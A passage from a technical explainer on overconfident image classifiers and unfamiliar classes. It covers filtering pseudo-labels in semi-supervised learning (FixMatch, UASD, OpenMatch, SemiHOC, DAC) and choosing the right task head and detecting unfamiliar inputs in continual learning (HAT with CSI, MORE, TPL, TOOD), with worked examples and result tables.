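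| Lower confidence on images in a new style, but unchanged accuracy | Covariate shift that the model handles well | Recalibrate on labelled images in that style |
| High confidence on a new class whose features overlap with a known one | The classifier never learned the difference | Add similar outliers or use a separate pretrained model, since distance in the same features will fail too |
| High confidence on an input far from the training features | The logits stay high away from the data | Combine the class probabilities with a distance score |
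| Ensemble members agree on a new class | A contracted posterior or members that are too similar | Don't treat agreement as evidence that the input is familiar |
| A "none of these" class catches some new classes and misses others | Training outliers that don't resemble the missed classes | Add more varied outliers and test on classes left out of training |
| AUROC well below 0.5 | A trained class in the unfamiliar set, images altered to fool the model, or a score with its sign reversed | Check the training classes, the source of the images and the direction of the score |

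## Filtering unlabelled data in semi-supervised learning

In semi-supervised learning, developers have a few labelled photographs and many unlabelled ones, which the model labels itself. The model's predictions are called pseudo-labels when it trains on them as if they were true labels. Most methods use only confident predictions, so a model that is confident about new classes will train on wrong answers.

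Large unlabelled collections often contain classes that are missing from the labelled data. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a developer who wants to recognise ten people but has only a few pictures of each. The developer adds a large collection of unlabelled faces, almost none of which belong to the ten people.

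### The training loop

FixMatch is a widely used method of this kind. Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diversify and Conquer*, build on it and use a confidence threshold of 0.95. The loop works like this:

1. Train the network on the labelled photographs.
2. Make a lightly altered copy of each unlabelled photograph, for example by flipping or cropping it, and let the network classify the copy.
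3. If the confidence is at least 0.95, use the predicted class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise, skip the photograph for now.
4. Train the network to give the same class for a heavily altered copy of the photograph.
5. Repeat with the updated network, which may now be confident about photographs that it skipped before.

In practice, each training step uses a small batch of labelled photographs and a larger batch of unlabelled ones. The loss on the *N* unlabelled photographs in a batch is

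$$L_u=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\max_k p_k(\text{light}_i)\ge 0.95\bigr]\,\ln p_{\hat y_i}(\text{heavy}_i)$$

where ŷ is the pseudo-label. The bracket equals 1 if the photograph passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.

The threshold works well when every photograph belongs to a known class and the model is calibrated, because about 95% or more of the accepted labels are then right. But calibration on familiar photographs doesn't show how confident the model will be on photographs of apples.

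### How a wrong pseudo-label strengthens itself

Suppose the ten-class model assigns "frog" a probability of 0.96 on the lightly altered copy of an apple image and 0.40 on the heavily altered copy. The first probability passes the threshold, so "frog" becomes the target for the heavily altered copy. The loss is 0.92, and its slope with respect to the frog logit is 0.40 − 1 = −0.60, so training raises that logit. The model becomes more confident that the apple is a frog, and the image is likely to pass the threshold again.

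The error can also spread. A pear with a confidence of 0.93 may share features with the apple, and a small increase in confidence would take it over the threshold. Kong and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias. Labelled frogs and dogs can correct the model when it mistakes one for the other, but the labelled set contains no apples, so no label directly contradicts the answer "frog" for an apple.

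An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 10,000 unlabelled photographs, 4,000 belong to known classes and 6,000 to new ones. The model accepts 2,800 of the known-class photographs and labels 95% of them, or 2,660, correctly. It also accepts 1,200 photographs of new classes, whose labels are all wrong. Pseudo-label accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{2{,}660}{2{,}800+1{,}200}=66.5\%$$

If the model had been near-random on the new classes, none of those photographs would have reached 0.95, and accuracy would have been 95%. The next table varies only the number of new-class photographs that pass.

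| New-class photographs accepted | Total accepted | Pseudo-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,800 | 95.0% |
| 300 (5%) | 3,100 | 85.8% |
| 1,200 (20%) | 4,000 | 66.5% |
| 2,400 (40%) | 5,200 | 51.2% |

If training on the wrong labels doubles the share of new-class photographs that pass, the model moves from the third row to the fourth. A confidence of 0.94 would keep an apple out of the current round as well as 0.10 would, but the near-random 0.10 leaves a much larger margin for later rounds.

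### Tests with new classes in the unlabelled data

The standard tests in 2018 took a labelled dataset and hid most of its labels, so every unlabelled image belonged to a known class. Oliver and colleagues instead trained networks to recognise the six animals in CIFAR-10, with 400 labelled images of each, and drew the unlabelled images from four classes. They varied how many of those four were among the six animals.

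Unlabelled images from the wrong classes could make a network less accurate than one trained on the labelled images alone. Oliver and colleagues did not readjust the training settings for each mixture, and they note that doing so might have narrowed the gap.

*Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (2025) points out a flaw in tests of this design. If the total number of unlabelled images is fixed, adding new classes leaves the network fewer familiar images to learn from, which may lower accuracy. The paper found that when the familiar images were held constant, new classes did not always reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it. The flaw can explain why unlabelled data helps less, but a shortage of familiar images should not make a network worse than one trained without any unlabelled images.

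Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the corrected design in *C-Score*. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels in total and 50,000 unlabelled familiar images, then added up to 50,000 images from other sources. They compared FixMatch with three other methods. FlexMatch adapts the threshold to each class, SoftMatch weights images by confidence instead of discarding those below a threshold, and DS3L weights images by similarity to the class averages. The table shows average accuracy over five runs with the largest additions.

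| Method | No unfamiliar images | CIFAR-100 added | House numbers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 71.3% | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| FlexMatch | 79.2% | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| SoftMatch | 72.7% | 60.0% | 68.8% |
| DS3L | 72.5% | 61.6% | 70.2% |

Adding CIFAR-100, the near set, lowered accuracy by 9 to 15 points even though the familiar images stayed the same. House numbers lowered it less. FixMatch was slightly more accurate with small additions of house numbers, handwritten digits or noise, but by no more than the usual variation between runs.

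Chen, Fu and colleagues argue that unfamiliar images can damage a model in ways its accuracy doesn't show. They support this mainly with a class concentration index, which measures how far the model's average probabilities over all unlabelled images are from uniform. For FixMatch, adding images of house numbers raised the index from 0.14 to 0.55 while accuracy barely changed.

This is good evidence that the model was not near-random on house numbers, but weaker evidence that it had become worse on familiar images. Suppose half the images are familiar and spread evenly over ten classes, and the model calls all the rest trucks. Its average prediction is then 0.55 for truck and 0.05 for each other class, which gives an index of 0.63 even if it classifies every familiar image correctly. CIFAR-100 raised the index only to 0.23 but reduced accuracy far more than house numbers did. The comparison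 also pairs the best accuracy reached in training with an index averaged over the last ten epochs, so it would miss a late fall in accuracy.

### Averaging past predictions

A network's mistakes on an unfamiliar image may change during training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Distribution Mismatch*, use this in a method called UASD (uncertainty-aware self-distillation). At epoch *t*, it averages the predictions from all earlier versions of the network:

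$$q_t(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}p(y\mid x;\theta_j)$$

If three versions of the model classify an apple as a frog, a bird and a truck, each with a probability of 1, averaging their predictions gives each class a probability of 0.33. If all three confidently classify a dog as a dog, the averaged probability stays near 1. The method rejects an image if its averaged confidence is below the average for held-out familiar images, and it recalculates this threshold every epoch.

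UASD also uses the averaged probabilities as training targets instead of assigning all the probability to the top class. An image that passes the filter with 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat keeps those probabilities as its target, so the loss doesn't push the model's confidence in dog above 0.7.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested the method with 100 labels per class, and the table gives the error rates. In the first two columns, half of the classes in the unlabelled data were new. In the last column, the labelled images came from CIFAR-100 and the unlabelled ones from Tiny ImageNet, with a mismatch of 86.5%.

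| Training | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 with Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 39.8% | 61.6% | 48.3% |
| Pseudo-labels | 43.3% | 62.4% | 53.3% |
| SWA (averages the network's weights) | 37.7% | 58.0% | 44.6% |
| UASD | 35.9% | 57.2% | 42.8% |

Ordinary pseudo-labels made the network worse in all three tests, while UASD improved it. SWA achieved more than half of UASD's improvement in each test, so much of the benefit may come from averaging in general. When the researchers removed parts of UASD, replacing the soft targets with hard labels greatly reduced accuracy, and removing the filter as well caused the largest loss.

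Averaging can't help if every version of the network makes the same mistake. It also requires enough labels for the network to learn the known classes. Kong and colleagues left UASD out of their later comparison because it had done worse than training on labelled images alone. Their CIFAR tests used only 5 to 25 labels per class, which may explain the different result.

### Separate detectors for each class

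OpenMatch adds a one-against-rest detector for each class to the classifier. The dog detector, for example, estimates the probability that an image shows a dog rather than anything else. Unlike softmax probabilities, the detectors' probabilities don't have to sum to one, so all ten detectors can give an apple a low probability.

The detectors can be overconfident too. *CaliMatch* (2025) reports that OpenMatch's detector generally overestimates its probabilities. Suppose it gives 1,000 unlabelled images a 0.9 probability of being familiar, but only 600 of them are. A developer who accepts all 1,000 would expect about 100 unfamiliar images but get 400. CaliMatch therefore calibrates both the classifier and the detector during training. Its calibration error (ECE) was lower than OpenMatch's on all four datasets tested.

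Calibration makes a fixed confidence threshold mean what the developer expects, but it doesn't necessarily improve how the model ranks examples by confidence. It could still help CaliMatch in another way, because selecting better unlabelled examples early in training changes what the network learns later.

Yuan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, replace softmax with a classifier that counts evidence for each class. If the evidence for class *k* is e_k, which can't be negative, the class probability and the uncertainty *u* are

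$$p_k=\frac{e_k+1}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad S=\sum_{j=1}^{K}(e_j+1)$$

With no evidence for any of ten classes, S is 10, every probability is 0.1 and the uncertainty is 1, which is the near-random output an apple should get. Evidence of 45 each for cat and dog gives each a probability of 0.46 but an uncertainty of only 0.1, so the classifier can distinguish an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one. Training has to ensure that new classes receive little evidence, and the method tries to do this by moving uncertain images toward a central region between the known classes. Yuan and colleagues report improvements of up to 3.25% over earlier methods when the unlabelled data are also imbalanced.

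### Overconfidence that builds up during training

A filter that works early in training may stop working later. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026) observed this in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, where classes are arranged in a tree, such as species within families. A photograph of a new species should get the label of the smallest group in the tree that contains it. As training went on, the network gave such photographs increasingly specific labels, until many ended up in the wrong group or species.

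SemiHOC has two remedies. The first is to add up the probabilities of everything within a group and assign the group as a pseudo-label if the total exceeds 0.95. Suppose the network gives a bird a probability of 0.50 for one finch species, 0.30 for another and 0.17 for an unknown finch. These add up to 0.97, so the network trains on "finch" without choosing a species.

The other remedy uses the timing of the labels. Wallin and colleagues found that most correct labels for a group appeared early, while wrong ones appeared later in separate waves. In each epoch, SemiHOC counts how many images receive each label for the first time. Once this number falls below 1% of its peak, SemiHOC stops giving that label to new images. In one experiment, many settings of this rule kept about 80% of the label assignments but only about 10% of the wrong ones.

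The table shows results on iNaturalist19, a collection of species photographs, with 50 labels per class. It reports the average number of steps in the tree between the predicted and correct positions, so lower is better.

| Training | Known classes | New classes | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| FixMatch-style pseudo-labels | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
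| SemiHOC | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

FixMatch-style labels made the network better on known classes and worse on new ones. A developer who measured only accuracy on known classes would have considered the training a success. With 10 labels per class, the FixMatch-style labels made the network slightly worse on known classes too. The average distance rose from 0.83 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 for SemiHOC.

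SemiHOC needs a meaningful tree of classes, which many applications lack. The new classes in the test also appeared in the unlabelled training images, so the results don't show how the network would handle a species absent from the training images.

### Losses that reward confidence

Some semi-supervised methods make the problem worse by design. Entropy minimisation adds a loss that lowers the entropy of the model's output on every unlabelled image, even those that belong to no known class. This is meant to move the boundaries between classes away from the data. When Oliver and colleagues tested on data without new classes, adding this loss to another method reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 13.9% to 13.1%, so a developer who tuned on data like this might well choose it.

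On an apple, the loss pushes in the opposite direction from the outlier penalty described earlier. A training step that lowers entropy changes each logit in proportion to

$$p_k\,(\ln p_k+H)$$

where *H* is the entropy of the output. If the output is exactly uniform, this is zero for every class and nothing changes. But any small lead grows. Suppose an apple gets 0.19 for dog and 0.09 for each of the other nine classes. One step of size 1 raises the dog logit by 0.115 and lowers each of the others by 0.013. If such steps acted directly on the logits, nine of them would raise the confidence from 0.19 to about 0.90.

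A threshold on pseudo-labels limits this effect, because an image with a confidence of 0.19 contributes nothing to the loss. Adding entropy minimisation removes that protection and can push the apple over the threshold. Developers who use both should at least apply the entropy loss only to images that a separate filter has accepted.

### Familiar images that the filter rejects

A stricter threshold keeps out more new classes but also rejects difficult familiar images, which may be the ones the model could learn most from. Suppose a higher threshold in the invented example accepts 1,500 familiar photographs, 99% of them correctly labelled, and 200 photographs of new classes. Pseudo-label accuracy rises from 66.5% to 87.4%, but the threshold now rejects 2,500 of the 4,000 familiar photographs and keeps mostly those the model already classifies easily.

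The pool can also differ from the labelled set without containing new classes. *Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch* (Calderon-Ramirez, Yang and Elizondo, 2022) lists differences in appearance, class frequencies and labelling practice. For a cartoon of a dog, the right confidence may be only 0.6, and a strict filter will discard the image along with the apples even though it could be useful for training.

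Kong and colleagues found that this loss can outweigh the benefit of filtering. They used several methods to train models on unlabelled images from both known and new classes, then measured accuracy on the known classes. The methods included their own, DAC, and IOMatch, which keeps the suspected outliers and trains on them as an extra class.

| Known classes and labels | Labelled only | FixMatch | OpenMatch | IOMatch | DAC |
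|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10, 5 labels each | 26.8% | 85.6% | 47.3% | 90.1% | 89.7% |
| 6 from CIFAR-10, 25 labels each | 34.5% | 92.4% | 61.8% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| 50 from CIFAR-100, 5 labels each | 23.5% | 50.4% | 52.4% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| 50 from CIFAR-100, 25 labels each | 45.1% | 69.9% | 68.0% | 69.9% | 71.1% |
| 20 from ImageNet, 1% labelled | 30.1% | 72.7% | 55.8% | 83.9% | 84.4% |

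FixMatch's only filter for new classes is its confidence threshold, yet it beat OpenMatch in four of the five rows, sometimes by a wide margin. With very few labels, a detector for new classes has low confidence on familiar images too and rejects most of them.

FixMatch also did far better than training on the labelled images alone, which seems to contradict Oliver and colleagues. The results probably differ because the unlabelled images in these tests included every known class and the network had very few labels to begin with. It probably also helped that the new classes in the CIFAR-10 test were vehicles, which are fairly easy to tell from animals. Mixed data can therefore be well worth using even when some pseudo-labels are wrong.

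DAC tries to avoid rejecting too many images by measuring how much ten output layers disagree. The layers are trained on shared features, with an added loss that makes their predictions on unlabelled images as independent as possible. Labelled examples keep the predictions similar on familiar images but not on images from new classes. The consensus score is based on exp(−d), where *d* is the total difference between two layers' probabilities, averaged over all pairs. Two layers with identical probabilities score 1, and two that assign all their probability to different classes score 0.14.

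An image whose rescaled score *s* falls below a threshold τ gets a reduced weight of (s/τ)^1.5, which is 0.35 at half the threshold. Adding this gradual rejection to the rest of the method raised accuracy from 64.2% to 65.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 82.3% to 84.4% on the ImageNet classes. Kong and colleagues had chosen the settings on the same CIFAR-100 task, so the gain there may be somewhat optimistic.

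Methods such as IOMatch keep the suspected outliers as an extra class. *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) warns that difficult familiar images can end up in that class too. The network then learns that an unusual dog is "none of these", which conflicts with what it learns from the labelled dogs.

Developers can check which problem they have by hand-labelling two small random samples, one of accepted photographs and one of rejected ones. In the invented example with the original threshold, about 67 of 200 accepted photographs would have wrong labels, and about 40 of 200 rejected ones would belong to known classes. Raising the threshold would reduce the first number but discard more familiar photographs, and lowering it would do the opposite. Improving both at once requires a model that better separates known classes from new ones, for example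 by being less confident about the new ones.

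## Choosing the right task in continual learning

In semi-supervised learning, confident answers about unknown classes put wrong labels into the training data. In continual learning, where a developer teaches a model one group of classes after another, such answers can make the model misclassify inputs from classes it has already learned.

Each group of classes is a task. When a new task arrives, most of the old training data is usually gone, and training on the new task alone tends to overwrite what the network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to give each task its own head (a separate output layer on a shared network) and protect the parts of the network that earlier heads depend on.

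In task-incremental learning, the model receives a task label with each test image, so it only has to use the head for that task. In class-incremental learning, it gets no task label and has to choose among all the classes it has learned.

Suppose a model has an animal head for cats and dogs and a vehicle head for cars and trucks. It answers with the class that has the highest probability across both heads. The table shows two possible outputs for a photograph of a truck.

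| Animal head | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Cat |
| Near-random | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Truck |

The vehicle head is right in both rows. Its answer is not chosen in the first row because the animal head, which never trained on vehicles, is even more confident. Each head therefore has to be near-random on the other head's classes. If the heads have different numbers of classes, comparing their rescaled confidences is fairer.

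### Choosing a class and choosing a task

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the problem into two probabilities. For an image *x* and class *j* of task *k*,

$$P(j,k\mid x)=P(j\mid x,k)\,P(k\mid x)$$

Each task's head gives a within-task probability, P(j | x, k), which is weighted by the task probability, P(k | x). If both tasks in the example have a probability of 0.5, cat still scores higher than truck, 0.485 to 0.45, because the animal head is overconfident. Truck scores higher once the vehicle task's probability is above 0.52.

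Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the two losses add up:

$$H_{\text{CIL}}\le H_{\text{WP}}+H_{\text{TP}}$$

Here H_CIL is the cross-entropy over all classes, H_WP is the loss within the right task, and H_TP is the loss for choosing the task. If H_WP is at most 0.1 and H_TP is at most 0.2, their sum, H_CIL, is at most 0.3, and the right class gets a probability of at least e^−0.3, or about 0.74.

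Kim, Xiao and colleagues then connect choosing the right task to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Each task gets a detector that estimates the probability that an image belongs to that task, and images from every other task count as unfamiliar. Good task probabilities can serve directly as good detectors. Good detectors also yield good task probabilities if the developer divides each detector's output by the sum of all the detectors' outputs.

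Rescaled confidence can serve as a simple detector in the truck example:

| | Overconfident animal head | Near-random animal head |
|---|---|---|
| Animal detector | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Vehicle detector | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the vehicle task | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probability of cat | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Probability of truck | 0.41 | 0.80 |

The link between detectors and task probabilities weakens as tasks accumulate. If task *k* is the right one and detector *i* has a loss of at most δ_i, the theorem gives

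$$H_{\text{TP}}\le e^{\delta_k}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl(1-e^{-\delta_i}\bigr)$$

where T is the number of tasks. The sum grows with every task, because small false alarms add up. Suppose each detector puts a probability of at least 0.905 on the correct verdict, which is a loss of at most 0.1. With two tasks, the right one gets at least 0.905. With ten tasks, nine false alarms of 0.095 can lower it to 0.51. Keeping it at 0.90 would require detectors that put about 0.988 on the correct verdict.

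The converse theorem proves that any good class-incremental model can also serve as a good detector for each task. Adding up the model's class probabilities within each task produces that detector, so the theorem doesn't mean that developers have to build separate ones. Kim, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their theory identifies what a model has to achieve but not how to train it.

All of this assumes that every image belongs to exactly one class in one task. A photograph of a dog in a car breaks this assumption if dogs and cars are in different tasks, because both heads should be confident. Tasks also overlap if one covers dog breeds and another covers kinds of animal. If a later dataset repeats an earlier class, Kim, Xiao and colleagues suggest treating its images of that class as more training data for the earlier task.

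### Testing whether better detection helps

Accuracy can fall by about half when a model has to choose the right head itself. Kim, Xiao and colleagues tested HAT, a method that learns which parts of the network matter to each task and masks them from later training. On CIFAR-100 divided into ten tasks of ten classes, HAT classified 84.0% of images correctly when told which task each image came from, and 41.1% when not told. If it is also 84.0% accurate whenever it picks the right head itself, it picked the right head about half the time.

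They then tried two ways of improving detection. ODIN works on a trained network, applying temperature scaling and slightly altering each image in the direction that raises the probability of the top class. CSI changes the training by using contrastive learning, which pulls the features of related images together and pushes those of unrelated images apart. It treats rotated copies of an image as unrelated to the original.

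The next table compares HAT combined with ODIN to HAT combined with CSI. AUROC measures how well each head separates its own task's test images from those of the other tasks. The starting values in the "told the task" column are for HAT without ODIN.

| Dataset and number of tasks | AUROC | Accuracy, told the task | Accuracy, not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 82.5% → 91.2% | 96.7% → 98.7% | 62.6% → 87.8% |
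| CIFAR-100, 10 | 77.8% → 84.5% | 84.0% → 92.0% | 41.2% → 63.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 | 75.4% → 86.5% | 85.0% → 94.3% | 25.8% → 54.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5 | 72.3% → 76.5% | 61.2% → 68.4% | 38.6% → 45.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 | 71.8% → 78.5% | 63.8% → 72.4% | 30.0% → 47.1% |

CSI raised accuracy in every row, partly through better detection and partly because the heads became better at telling their own classes apart. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, most of the 22-point gain seems to come from choosing the right head more often. By a rough calculation, if HAT had still picked the right head 49% of the time, raising within-task accuracy to 92.0% would have brought overall accuracy to only about 45%. The effect is clearer on CIFAR-10, where within-task accuracy was already 96.7% and had little room to rise.

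HAT with CSI stored no old images, but it was more accurate on CIFAR-100 than DER++, the best method in the comparison that stored some. DER++ reached 53.7% accuracy with 2,000 stored images.

ODIN gave mixed results with other methods. For DER++, AUROC rose from 86.0% to 88.2% and accuracy from 53.7% to 55.3%. For BiC, which corrects a bias toward recently learned classes, both fell. The two measures moved in opposite directions for LwF, which trains each new version of the network to match the previous one's outputs. AUROC fell from 88.3% to 87.1%, while accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%. Kim, Xiao and colleagues explain that LwF is strongly biased toward recent tasks and ODIN's temperature happened to correct this.

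### Why heads need a common scale

The LwF result is possible because the AUROC here is computed from one task's outputs at a time, while the final answer depends on comparing outputs across tasks. Suppose the animal head has a confidence of 0.99 on every animal and 0.97 on every vehicle, and the vehicle head has 0.90 on every vehicle and 0.60 on every animal. Each head perfectly separates its own images from the other's, so both have an AUROC of 1. But the animal head has the higher confidence on every vehicle, so the system gets all the vehicles wrong.

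Heads trained separately can easily produce outputs on different scales, because nothing in training compares them. The problem is worse when the system compares raw logits, as Kim, Xiao and colleagues' main method does, because a logit of 7 may be low for one head and high for another.

To fix this, they multiply each head's logits by a number α and add a number β, with a separate pair for each head. They fit these numbers on a small set of stored images from all the tasks. If the animal head usually gives its correct class a logit of 12 and the vehicle head usually gives 6, an α of 0.5 for the animal head puts them on the same scale. A truck image with a logit of 7 for cat and 6 for truck then gets 3.5 for cat, so the answer changes from cat to truck.

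On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, this correction raised the accuracy of HAT with CSI from 63.3% to 65.2%. For SupSup, which gives each task its own subnetwork, the correction barely changed accuracy with CSI, from 65.1% to 65.2%. The largest gain was on Tiny ImageNet with five tasks, where the accuracy of HAT with CSI rose from 45.7% to 51.7%. The benefit of a common scale evidently depends on how much the heads' scales differed before the correction.

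### Other ways to choose a head

An older approach picks the head whose output has the lowest entropy. In the truck example, the vehicle head has an entropy of 0.33, while the animal head has 0.13 when it is overconfident and 0.69 when it is near-random. Entropy therefore selects the same head as confidence in both cases. This is always true for two-class heads, because both measures depend only on the larger probability. With more classes they can differ, but entropy still fails when a head is confident about another task's images.

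HyperNet, which generates part of its network's settings from the task, uses entropy in this way. On CIFAR-10 with five tasks, Kim, Xiao and colleagues measured its accuracy at 49.3% with entropy and 53.4% when they took the largest output across all heads. Other methods identify the task from a whole batch of images, which works only if every image comes from the same task. One of these, iTAML, was right only 33.5% of the time on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks when it received images one at a time.

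**Stored images as outliers.** Many continual learning methods keep a few images from each task and replay them during later training, so that the network doesn't forget the old classes. Kim, Ke and Liu (2022), in *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay*, use the stored images to teach each new head what lies outside its task. Their method, MORE, works as follows:

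1. Add a head for the new task, with one extra output for images from other tasks.
2. Train it on the new task's images with their labels, and on the stored images with the extra output as their label. Masks like HAT's protect the features that earlier heads use.
3. Retrain each earlier head's output layer so that it also assigns the newer tasks' images to its extra output.
4. At test time, ignore the extra outputs and choose the class with the highest probability across all heads.

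The extra output is a "none of these" class like the one described earlier, so even a two-class head can give both classes a low probability. MORE also multiplies each head's probabilities by a factor that grows as the image gets closer to one of that head's class averages in feature space.

Step 3 is necessary because the first head trains before any other task exists, so it has no outliers to train on. Step 3 only partly solves this problem, because the features stay fixed and may not separate the old classes from the new ones.

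**Likelihood ratios.** Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that ordinary detectors ignore useful information. A detector for new inputs in general can't know what those inputs will look like. When a system chooses between tasks it has learned, the alternatives are the other learned tasks, and stored images show what they look like. Their method, TPL, therefore scores each task *t* by the ratio

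$$\frac{p(x\mid t)}{p(x\mid \text{other tasks})}$$

In their one-dimensional example, a task's images are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other tasks' images have the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.1. An image at 0 is the most typical of the task, but its density is ten times higher under the other tasks. An image at 1 is less typical of the task but almost certainly belongs to it. A detector that used only the task's own density would wrongly rank the image at 0 as more likely to belong to the task than the image at 1.

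Lin and colleagues prove that if both distributions are known, ranking images by this ratio gives the highest possible AUROC. In practice, TPL estimates the densities from distances in feature space and combines the ratio with a score based on the logits, so the guarantee depends on how good the estimates are. They report that TPL clearly outperforms strong earlier methods, and that adding a step to put its task models on a common scale had little effect.

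### Images from no task learned so far

Choosing a head assumes that one of them is right. Neither the animal head nor the vehicle head is right for an apple, but the task probabilities still sum to one, so the system still picks one. It therefore also needs to reject an image when even the best head has low confidence. This rejects the apple only if every head is near-random on it. A ratio between learned tasks doesn't solve the problem, because it can strongly favour one task for an image that is far from all of them.

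The right response to an image can also change over time. A model should reject a truck before it learns vehicles and answer "truck" afterwards. With separate heads, the animal head's target stays the same, because it should be near-random on trucks at both stages. With a single softmax over all classes, using trucks as outliers in the first stage trains the model toward uniform output on them, which the second stage then has to reverse.

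Evaluators have to decide whether future classes count as unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (Udayangani, Salim and colleagues, 2026) tests the model just before each new task, so a sequence of five tasks gives four tests. Test images from all learned tasks count as familiar, and those from the next task count as unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) counts every later task as unfamiliar. Under both rules, the unfamiliar classes change from step to step, so a change in AUROC may come from the model or from an easier or harder test.

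Gupta and colleagues compared more than 450 combinations of continual learning methods and detection methods on CIFAR-100. Simple scores such as confidence, entropy, the largest logit and energy were the most reliable. Mahalanobis distance and other scores that depend on stored feature statistics usually did worse, because the features keep changing as the network learns. An exception was iCaRL, which classifies images by their distance to stored class averages. Mahalanobis distance did better with iCaRL than with a network retrained on all the data at every step.

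A more accurate model was not always a better detector. With ten tasks, DynamicER, which enlarges the network for each task, had an average accuracy of 59.6% over the sequence, compared with 45.6% for LwF. But DynamicER's confidence had an AUROC of 58.3%, compared with 61.3% for LwF. Both were far below the 74.5% AUROC of a network retrained on all the data.

Adding outlier exposure helped some methods and made others much worse. The table shows results for ten tasks, with confidence as the score. "Replay" is ordinary training on both new and stored images, and ER-ACE is a variant of it.

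| Method | Average accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 54.4% → 54.1% | 64.8% → 71.7% |
| DynamicER | 59.6% → 66.5% | 58.3% → 60.8% |
| BiC | 62.0% → 55.9% | 64.7% → 72.1% |
| ER-ACE | 57.2% → 50.7% | 65.5% → 66.1% |
| LwF | 45.6% → 26.3% | 61.3% → 59.4% |
| iCaRL | 57.7% → 24.9% | 62.8% → 55.2% |

The familiar and unfamiliar test images all came from CIFAR-100, so the gains can't come from recognising a different source. The losses mean a developer can't assume outlier exposure will work with a given continual learning method. PixMix, which mixes training images with pictures of fractals, was safer. With ten tasks, it improved accuracy and AUROC for every method in the table except ER-ACE, which lost about two points of accuracy.

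Udayangani and colleagues looked for a method that stores no old images. They kept the weights of a large pretrained network fixed and trained only small additions to it. Detection was worse when older tasks served as the familiar data, even though the classifier they started from retained old classes well.

TA-KAN builds its classifier from bell-shaped functions of each feature and makes them narrower for older tasks. A full-width function falls to 0.61 of its maximum one grid step from its centre, and a half-width function falls to 0.14, so an unfamiliar image near an old class activates that class less. The system estimates which task an image resembles by comparing the image's features with a learned summary of each task, and multiplies its confidence by the similarity score of the closest match.

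On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, this reduced the average FPR95 from 63.5% to 55.8%, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 78%. On ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as sketches, cartoons and other artwork, FPR95 fell by at most about three points. Udayangani and colleagues attribute the difference to variety within the classes, since narrow functions may also respond weakly to an unusual drawing of a known object. MORE, which was also in the comparison, had the advantage of stored images, but its AUROC on CUB-200 was about the same as an ordinary linear classifier's.

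### Scores drift as tasks accumulate

A model can stay accurate on an old task and still lose the ability to tell that task's images from unfamiliar ones. ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026), in *TOOD*, call this OOD forgetting. They measure it as the drop in a task's AUROC from when the model learns the task to the end of the sequence. Their unfamiliar images belong to no task in the sequence, so the set stays the same throughout.

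In one experiment, iCaRL was trained on CIFAR-10 in five tasks. Its accuracy on the first task stayed high, but the AUROC of the energy score on that task fell by 35 points. The average energy of the first task's images dropped from about 18 to 6, while unfamiliar images stayed between 6 and 8. A threshold chosen after the first task would later reject many of that task's images.

ElAraby and colleagues explain that training on new classes raises the new classes' logits relative to the old ones. Replaying old images preserves the order of the old classes' logits, which is enough for accuracy, but doesn't fix their level, which the energy score depends on. Distance scores become less reliable because unfamiliar images end up closer to some known class as new classes fill the feature space. On CIFAR-10, the median distance from an unfamiliar image to the nearest familiar one fell by about 28%.

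TOOD corrects the level without retraining. It computes a separate energy for each task's classes and shifts it by the difference between two averages measured on stored images:

$$E_t(x)=\ln\sum_{c\in\text{task }t}e^{z_c},\qquad S(x)=\max_t\bigl[E_t(x)+\mu_{\text{latest}}-\mu_t\bigr]$$

Here μ_t is the average of E_t over stored images from task *t*, and μ_latest is the same average for the newest task. Suppose the averages are 6 for animals and 18 for vehicles, the newest task. A new photograph of a dog has an energy of 7 for animals and 3 for vehicles, while a photograph of an apple has 2 for animals and 8 for vehicles. The ordinary energy score is 7.0 for the dog and 8.0 for the apple, so the apple looks more familiar. Raising the animal energies by 12, the difference between the averages, gives the dog a score of 19 and the apple 14, so the dog correctly looks more familiar. Adding 12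 to every image's overall score would not have changed the order.

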